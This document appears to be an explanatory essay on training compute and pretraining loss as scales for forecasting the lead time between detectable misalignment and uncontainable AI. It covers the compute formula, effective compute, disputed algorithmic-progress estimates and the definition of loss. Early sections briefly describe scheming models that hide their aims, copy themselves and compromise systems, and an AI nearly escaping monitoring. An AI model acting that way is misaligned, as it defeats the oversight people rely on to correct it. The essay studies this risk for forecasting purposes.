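# Training compute and pretraining loss as measures of distance to dangerous AI

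## What it means to measure distance to dangerous AI

Training compute and pretraining loss both describe how far a developer has advanced an AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts unseen text during pretraining, an early stage of its development. Engineers use both numbers to plan and monitor training runs. People who worry about losing control of AI also use them to say how far present models are from dangerous AI, either in orders of magnitude more compute or in how much lower the loss would have to be.

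In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should adopt loss as a common metric to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Within two weeks, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

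People use the two numbers this way to estimate how long it would take, after people have clearly seen misalignment in a model, for somebody to build a model that nobody could contain. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### The warning point and the danger point

The *warning point* is the lowest level of ability at which people can clearly detect misalignment in a model. The *danger point* is the lowest level at which people could not contain a misaligned model, because it could defeat their attempts to correct it or shut it down. *Lead time* is the calendar time between reaching the two. During that time, developers and governments know they have a problem and can still act on it.

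Both points depend on people as well as on models. Better detection moves the warning point earlier, and stronger security moves the danger point later. The warning may not come first. Developers have so far relied on human evaluators to spot bad behaviour and penalise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this stops working once AI systems can misbehave in ways that humans can't notice or understand. A model that schemes, hiding its aims from its overseers while it works towards them, could make many copies of itself and compromise other systems before anyone found out, in which case the lead time would be zero or less.

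*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, says that AI companies have already received warning signs and have not reacted in any meaningful way. On that view, the lead time is already running out. Someone who requires stronger evidence for clear detection will place the warning later and get a shorter lead time from the same facts. A stated lead time therefore means little unless its author says what would count as a warning.

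The danger point is not sharply defined either. In the theoretical model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the hazard of a catastrophe rises with capability and adds up over time, so a single danger point is a simplification. An upper bound is easier to argue for. In a 2023 report on the speed of AI progress for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson wrote that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity for good, if it wanted to. If he is right, the danger point lies at or below that level.

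Even a long lead time helps only if people use it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI nearly escaping from an international coalition with tight monitoring. Such a coalition might learn from the scare and be more careful next time, but according to the same page, the present world looks nothing like this.

### Gap, speed and time

Turning a warning into a forecast takes some account of what comes next. The research group EleutherAI made the point in a 2026 post on modelling whether people can keep AI under control: any early warning system depends on a predictive model of outcomes. The simplest such model needs a scale on which the warning point and the danger point both have a place, so that subtraction gives the gap between them. It also needs the speed at which the leading models move along that scale. Then

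lead time = gap ÷ average speed.

Road travel works the same way. If two towns are 300 kilometres apart, the drive takes three hours at 100 kilometres an hour and five hours at 60, so a traveller who knows only the distance cannot tell when she will arrive. If she speeds up on the way, she will arrive sooner than she would have at her starting speed. The formula therefore uses the average speed over the whole stretch, because the speed on the day of the warning may change.

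Davidson's Open Philanthropy report applied this formula to a related question: how long will it take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could perform all of them? He measured the gap in effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, and his best guess was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. In a simple version of the calculation, where AI doesn't help with research, the effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by about 0.4 once developers can no longer claim a larger share of the world's AI chips. The average is about 0.5, and 4 ÷ 0.5 gives eight years. Dividing by the initial rate would have given less than six. When Davidson let AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, his best guess fell to about five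 years, although the gap was the same.

Davidson's milestones are economic, however, and he warned that his framework cannot directly predict some others that matter more here, such as the arrival of AI with superhuman skill at deception or of AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. These are close to what the warning point and the danger point are meant to mark. Davidson thought they plausibly correlate with things his framework can predict, but someone still has to work out how they are related.

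Another approach builds the scale from capability milestones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both use an index of capability that starts at 0 with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and reaches 1 with an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both use an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a lab at full speed would cover this distance in 18 months. The index defines a distance between any two levels of capability, but it belongs to a theoretical model. An engineer can't measure where a finished system falls on it, and would need a quantity she can count or test.

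### How developers train a language model

Training supplies such quantities. A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. It works on text cut into *tokens*, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model receives passages from a very large body of data and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. This process repeats over the whole body of data.

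Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Each operation is one *FLOP*. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts each token of unseen text, on average. It falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next.

Pretraining produces a *base model*. In its account of building MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) says that the early stages of training give a model broad predictive competence and knowledge but do not specify how it should behave. *Post-training* shapes that behavior, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others. Kaplan says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Pachocki nonetheless regards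 pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence, and most of the other methods as ways of using the intelligence it already has.

Training runs differ so much in size that people usually plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal ratios. One *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, and a doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. In 2023, Davidson had already referred to a training run of 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The smaller run would be indistinguishable from zero on an ordinary axis that fits both, but on a logarithmic axis they are at 19 and about 24.5.

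Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so its rate is easy to state. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, per year. At this rate, developers would need five years to cross a gap of three orders of magnitude in actual compute.

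### Three tests of a scale

Dividing the gap by the speed is only as reliable as the scale used to measure them, which depends partly on whether people can measure the quantity in the same way for different models. A count of operations means much the same at every company, provided that the company discloses it. Loss is harder to compare, because it is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. On the day Pachocki's proposal appeared, the LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This lowers the loss per token, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

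Differences in training data also make losses hard to compare, since a model can predict a test text well partly because it has trained on similar text. Patel and Han varied their models' training data, so they compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by loss on one fixed dataset. How much this matters depends on the purpose. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it is acceptable at first if nobody can compare the figures across companies, because how they change within one family of models matters most.

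Suppose that one order of magnitude of compute separates a model that never deceives its evaluators from one that sometimes does. We can infer what the next order of magnitude will bring only if equal steps on the scale correspond to equal changes in dangerous ability. A scale without this property may still rank models correctly, showing which of two is nearer to the danger point but not whether the remaining distance is large or small. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example in which pretraining loss does not even rank models correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 for general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

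The remaining test is whether the quantity changes at a steady rate, so that its past rate is a guide to its future rate. Loss has recently failed this test. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in the trend in February 2026. To close an illustrative gap of 0.05, OpenAI would need two years and three months at the older rate and less than four months at the newer one.

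Unequal steps in a measure harm a forecast more than an unsteady speed of progress does. A forecaster divides the remaining distance by the speed, and if she understands why the speed changes, she can account for the changes. If the steps are unequal, she does not know how large the remaining distance is.

### Rival scales, and the appeal of compute and loss

Some other scales measure what models can do, which is closer to what people want to know. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of test problems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) scores about 159. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a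 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These tests can hardly measure how much better a later model is. A combined index or a time horizon can keep rising, but only as long as people keep adding harder tasks.

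These scales also don't advance steadily. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated estimates, reports that time horizons used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3 times a year, but that among recent models they double about every three and a half months, or grow about ten times a year. The choice of test can also affect the result. Epoch AI's 2026 study of whether AI progress has sped up found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but no sign of it in an index built from the coding test WeirdML V2.

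Compute and loss are continuous, so even a slightly larger run or slightly better predictions will change them. Compute is limited only by what developers can afford and build. Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, but above that floor, better predictions still lower it. Lorica observes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

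Developers can also know both numbers before a training run begins, which matters to anyone who wants to set a limit before a model exists. They choose the compute, and loss follows compute so smoothly that it forms a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. As the textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains, a team can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to a large model. This method predicts only the loss, however. When OpenAI published its record, Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the axis.

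## What an order of magnitude of training compute measures

Developers often keep the training compute of their models to themselves. An outsider who knows the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, can still estimate it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule by counting the operations a transformer, now the standard design for language models, performs on each token.

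### Six operations per parameter and token

The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number from an earlier part of the network and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter.

In the backward pass, the training procedure starts from the prediction error and works back through the network. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed, to adjust the parameters, and if each intermediate number changed, to continue to the layer before. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter.

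*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (1.746 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Many recent models need one adjustment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a *mixture-of-experts* model. It sends each token through a small selection of its sub-networks, so only 49 billion parameters do any work on a given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for it, which gives

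6 × (4.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is about 31 times GPT-3's, or 1.5 orders of magnitude more. Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would give 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which overstates the compute by 1.5 orders of magnitude. The largest runs of any developer have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro is roughly one order of magnitude behind them.

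Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. GPT-3 uses over three times as many parameters on each token as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro took more compute to train because it trained on 110 times as much text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. That is nearly three times GPT-3's compute, though Qwen3-4B is more than 40 times smaller.

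### What the count leaves out

The formula leaves out *attention*, the operations that relate each token to earlier tokens in a transformer's context. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that attention increases compute by a fraction of about n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens in the context and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. In a model with a width of 10,000, a context of 1,000 tokens adds less than 1%. A context of a million tokens would add over 800%, so 6ND would omit most of the compute. Kaplan's correction does not fit DeepSeek's model either, because that model was designed for million-token contexts and uses compressed forms of attention that avoid much of this extra compute.

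A FLOP also counts as one operation whatever the precision of the numbers, although chips can often process less precise numbers faster. When DeepSeek compares the computation needed to run its models, it converts operations into equivalent 8-bit ones. DeepSeek-V4 stores some of its parameters in only 4 bits. Current chips don't multiply faster as a result, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could do these multiplications a third more efficiently, which would leave the FLOP count unchanged.

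Reinforcement learning needs its own formula because the model has to write answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations for every token the model writes and 6N for the learning step, or 8N in total. Some methods also run a fixed reference copy of the model over each answer, which raises the total to 10N. Applying the formula requires knowing how many answers the model wrote and how long they were, but developers publish little about either. This mattered little when officials were drafting the EU's AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but post-training has since become a much larger source of ability.

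Deciding what compute to count is harder when models learn from other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the compute. Nobody could have made DistilBERT without BERT, so an analyst could defend putting DistilBERT's training compute at either 3% or 103% of BERT's.

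Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same question. Suppose a model with 10N parameters writes all D tokens of training text for a model with N parameters. Writing the text takes 2 × 10N × D = 20ND operations, and training on it takes 6ND. If the developer then reuses the text to train five more models, there is no obvious way to divide the 20ND among the six models. DeepSeek-V4's post-training has this structure, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding and then distilled them into one.

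The count excludes most of a leading developer's research compute. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. If a run becomes unstable and engineers restart it from a saved copy, D also excludes the tokens that didn't contribute to the finished model.

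The gap between two models is a ratio, so these omissions would cancel if they were always the same multiple of the final run, but the multiple changes. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

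Whether to count exploratory compute or only the final training run depends on which developer is being assessed. A leading developer has to do the exploration, but a competitor that has learned from the leader what works can skip much of it, so the final run is a better guide to how much compute the competitor needs to catch up. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, calls for a clear standard for measuring and reporting training compute, mainly because some laws and policies use it as a threshold.

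### Effective compute

Even a complete count of operations would not measure what a developer achieved with them, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less compute. Analysts who account for these improvements use *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has improved since a chosen reference year.

To estimate how much a newer training method improves on an older one, researchers choose a target, usually a certain loss on a fixed body of text. They divide the compute the older method needs to reach the target by the compute the newer method needs. The result is the newer method's *compute multiplier*, also known as its compute-equivalent gain. If the older method needs 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and the newer one 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, the multiplier is 4. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the newer method then has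 an effective compute of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in units of the older method's FLOP. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this moves the run from 24 to 24.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the procedure to how economists measure productivity. They cannot observe productivity directly, so they attribute to it whatever output growth they cannot explain by growth in labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise estimated as the improvement in models that growth in compute does not explain, so any mistake about the effect of compute will carry over into the estimate.

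The most widely used estimate is of this kind. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to results on three standard collections of text, using the 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had enough information. In the formula, loss falls as parameters and data increase, and each year has the same effect as multiplying both by a constant. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

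A halving time of 8.4 months corresponds to an annual gain of about 2.7 times, and the ends of the interval correspond to 6.3 and 1.8 times. Over five years, the fastest rate would add four orders of magnitude to effective compute, while the slowest would add 1.3.

Ho and colleagues also extended their trend from 2014 to 2023, which gave a total gain of about 22,000 times. Actual compute grew about a million times over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. They warned against relying on this figure because they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Developers tended to introduce better methods and larger runs together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the formula does not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data.

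The formula also treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since discussed this problem in Epoch AI's essay. An objection by the researcher Parker Whitfill implies that true growth could be up to nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Why effective compute is not one number

Ho and colleagues' preferred formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. They tried other formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well.

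The *reducible loss* is the part of the loss above the floor, which better models could still remove. Suppose, for example, that it falls in proportion to C<sup>−0.10</sup> under an old method and C<sup>−0.15</sup> under a new one, and that both methods reach the same loss at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

When the new method's training compute grows 100 times, from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, its reducible loss falls by a factor of 100<sup>0.15</sup>, or about 2. The old method's compute must grow 1,000 times, to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, to reach the same loss, because 1,000<sup>0.10</sup> is also about 2. The new method therefore needs a tenth of the compute at this scale. The same calculation at other scales gives the following.

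| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 0.1 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 1 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 10 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 100 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,000 |

The multiplier is the square root of C/10<sup>18</sup>, because 0.15/0.10 − 1 = 0.5. A researcher who tried the new method at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would find it one-tenth as compute-efficient as the old one and might well abandon it.

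If a developer adopts the new method at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, invents nothing more, and trains ever larger models until she reaches 10<sup>24</sup>, her actual compute grows by four orders of magnitude. Her effective compute grows by six if she counts in the old method's FLOP and by four if she counts in the new method's. Both counts are correct, so when Davidson puts the gap between two levels of AI at four orders of magnitude of effective compute, the gap has a definite size only if the reference method is stated.

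Even for two fixed methods and a given amount of compute, the multiplier depends on which method's run we start from. The table starts from runs with the new method. If we start instead from a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the old method, the new method reaches the same loss with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the multiplier is 100 instead of 1,000.

### Gains that grow with scale

Real methods can differ in this way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared transformers with LSTMs, a design that transformers began to replace in 2017. They trained small models of both kinds on the same web text, the largest with 29 million parameters, and subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses to get the reducible loss. This fell as C<sup>−0.067</sup> for LSTMs and as C<sup>−0.093</sup> for modern transformers. With those exponents, the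 transformer's multiplier nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers has the same effect as multiplying compute by 352. Ho and colleagues, whose formula uses the same exponents for every design, had estimated that the transformer was equivalent to only about 7 times the compute at a similar scale.

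A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but in 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues included multiply the gain by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total gain. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain from algorithms could be only a factor of about 20.

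They also tested the changes together. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7x, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9x. Multiplying published gains together is therefore likely to overestimate their combined effect.

The weak point is the extrapolation. In an essay on an earlier version of the paper, Epoch AI objects that the experiments went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the result for 2023 is extrapolated at least four orders of magnitude beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They may also have failed to find the best settings for large LSTMs, which few people have studied. It seems safer to conclude that the transformer's advantage grows with scale than to rely on the figure of 3,360.

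Forethought's 2026 research note *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version's fits to show how this affects the rate of progress. With compute growing as it did historically, the total gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold, equivalent to a halving time of about 7 months. With compute fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain was 155-fold, equivalent to a halving time of about 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain still came from a single change, the switch to transformers.

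Other methods differ in whether their multipliers grow with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports changes to the transformer whose multipliers do grow. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) compares a new design with a mixture-of-experts transformer and finds the same exponent for both, with a multiplier between 1.13 and 1.29 and no trend over four scales. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of 2 over ordinary transformers, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute.

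If the constant gain of 2 is right, the rate of progress depends entirely on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the multiplier for a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The multiplier stays at 2 relative to ordinary transformers, so by that measure there is no progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for why so many gains have favoured large runs. Developers were planning ever larger runs, so they looked for methods that would work well in them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, and they could then find more than the past record suggests.

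### Byrnes's critique of the usual figures

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things, so their apparent agreement is not evidence for any of them. Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and others studied AI prices and found an improvement of about threefold a year.

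His objection to the eight-month figure builds on Gundlach and colleagues' results. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger models, the historical method would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms after 2018, even though nobody had improved an algorithm.

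Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure involves double counting. A company might run its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buy more chips, and fall to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they might regard this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An analyst who multiplies that gain by the growth in the company's compute will count it twice, since the company has more chips but uses them only as well as before. Byrnes also thinks the price study concerns the cost of running models, not training them, and mostly reflects the distillation of large models into small ones.

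His own estimate is much lower. Leaving aside the transformer and the choice of good settings for it, he believes that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, longer contexts and reinforcement learning separately, and does not deny that they matter.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering optimisations for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, and other divisions would fit equally well.

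Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and is no expert on the subject, and he has revised it heavily after criticism. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the earlier version, disputed his estimate that engineering optimisations had brought gains of up to 20 times. It put the gains at about 2 times, because large training runs use about the same share of their chips' maximum speed as they used to. In the revised post, Byrnes largely agrees about utilisation and applies the factor of 20 only to comparisons with a crude early implementation on the same hardware.

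His criticism of the eight-month figure is stronger than his estimate of 30% a year. The criticism requires only that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues observed within the range they tested. The gains are still real, since a developer who trains at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP gets the transformer's full benefit at that scale. But a forecaster who assumes that the compute needed for a given performance will keep halving every eight months after compute stops growing would be counting gains that depended on that growth.

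### Better data or better recipes

Epoch AI's essay gives another reason to doubt that new algorithms explain the fastest estimated efficiency gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, and the design differences between the two look too modest to explain that. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) attributes most of what people call algorithmic progress to data. Millidge even thinks better data partly explains the recent success of reinforcement learning, since models now start out good enough to earn some reward.

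Patel and Han ran an experiment to compare the importance of the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture and training settings) and a public collection of text. They trained small models with combinations of these recipes and texts, at five compute budgets from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and used the same tokenizer throughout. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The texts ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

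The ten benchmarks used to compare the models, together known as OLMES, are fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and changing the recipe had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

Multiplied together, these would make 44. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the text together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. That yearly rate is about half what Ho and colleagues found. At one budget, Patel and Han also trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text, and found that adding the separate effects of recipe and text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But independent effects on a test score need not multiply when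 converted into compute, and in this case they did not.

The ratio of data gains to recipe gains may be very different in large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from careful filtering. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and if filtering leaves too little text, the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The gain from recipes, however, may be larger at the frontier. Patel and Han think new recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit it into memory, a benefit that a test at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP cannot show.

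They also tuned few settings apart from the learning rate and did not study synthetic data or expert-written text, both of which developers now spend heavily on. Their result is good evidence that data accounts for much of the efficiency gain in small models, but only weak evidence of data's share at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

### The choice of target

The multiplier depends on which result is measured as well as on scale. In Patel and Han's experiment, the recipe of the open model GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's older recipe on the ten tests at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, but better by loss on a fixed text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse on the same tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material does not help much with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile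 might well do better than OpenWebText on a coding test.

This is one reason published rates vary so much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The estimates for pretraining in Epoch AI's essay run from about 1.1 to 300 times when their margins of error are included. The rates below differ in target, scale and the kinds of improvement they include.

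| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 0.43 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, relative to LSTMs | 2.1 times | 0.32 |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests, at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1.57 times | 0.20 |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer | At most about 1.3 times | 0.11 |
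| Epoch AI | General ability, including gains from post-training | About 10 times | 1.0 |

The last figure is Ho's best guess, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year. It is so much higher partly because it includes post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. An estimate based on pretraining loss would not include any of that gain.

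For some targets no multiplier exists because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, if an older method levels off before it reaches the target, no amount of compute will get it there. Long tasks may be an example. According to Byrnes, the original transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. Later forms of attention removed that obstacle. If a dangerous ability, such as carrying out a plan over several days, requires a model to keep track of very long records, its distance from the models of 2018 might have no finite value in effective compute, even though both the old and the new models have a definite training compute in FLOP.

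## What a fall in pretraining loss measures

Most of the estimates of effective compute above use a certain loss as their target, so they depend on what loss measures. To calculate it, a tester has a base model predict each token of some unseen text. Each time, she takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and drops the minus sign. Pretraining loss is the average of these numbers over the text:

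L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the expression after "ln" is the probability that the model gives to token t, given the tokens before it. Researchers also call the loss *cross-entropy* or *log-perplexity*.

### A three-token example

Suppose the text is "Snow is white", with one token per word, and the model gives the three tokens the following probabilities.

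| Token | Probability | Minus the natural logarithm | Minus the base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| is | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| white | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Whole sentence | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the three probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The loss is 6.91 ÷ 3, or 2.30.

This figure is in *nats* per token, the unit used with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to 3.32 *bits* per token. *Perplexity* is e<sup>L</sup>, which here is 10, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Bits per byte* is the total number of bits divided by the size of the text in bytes. "Snow is white" has 13 characters, including spaces, and each takes one byte, so its total of 9.97 bits works out to 0.77 bits per byte.

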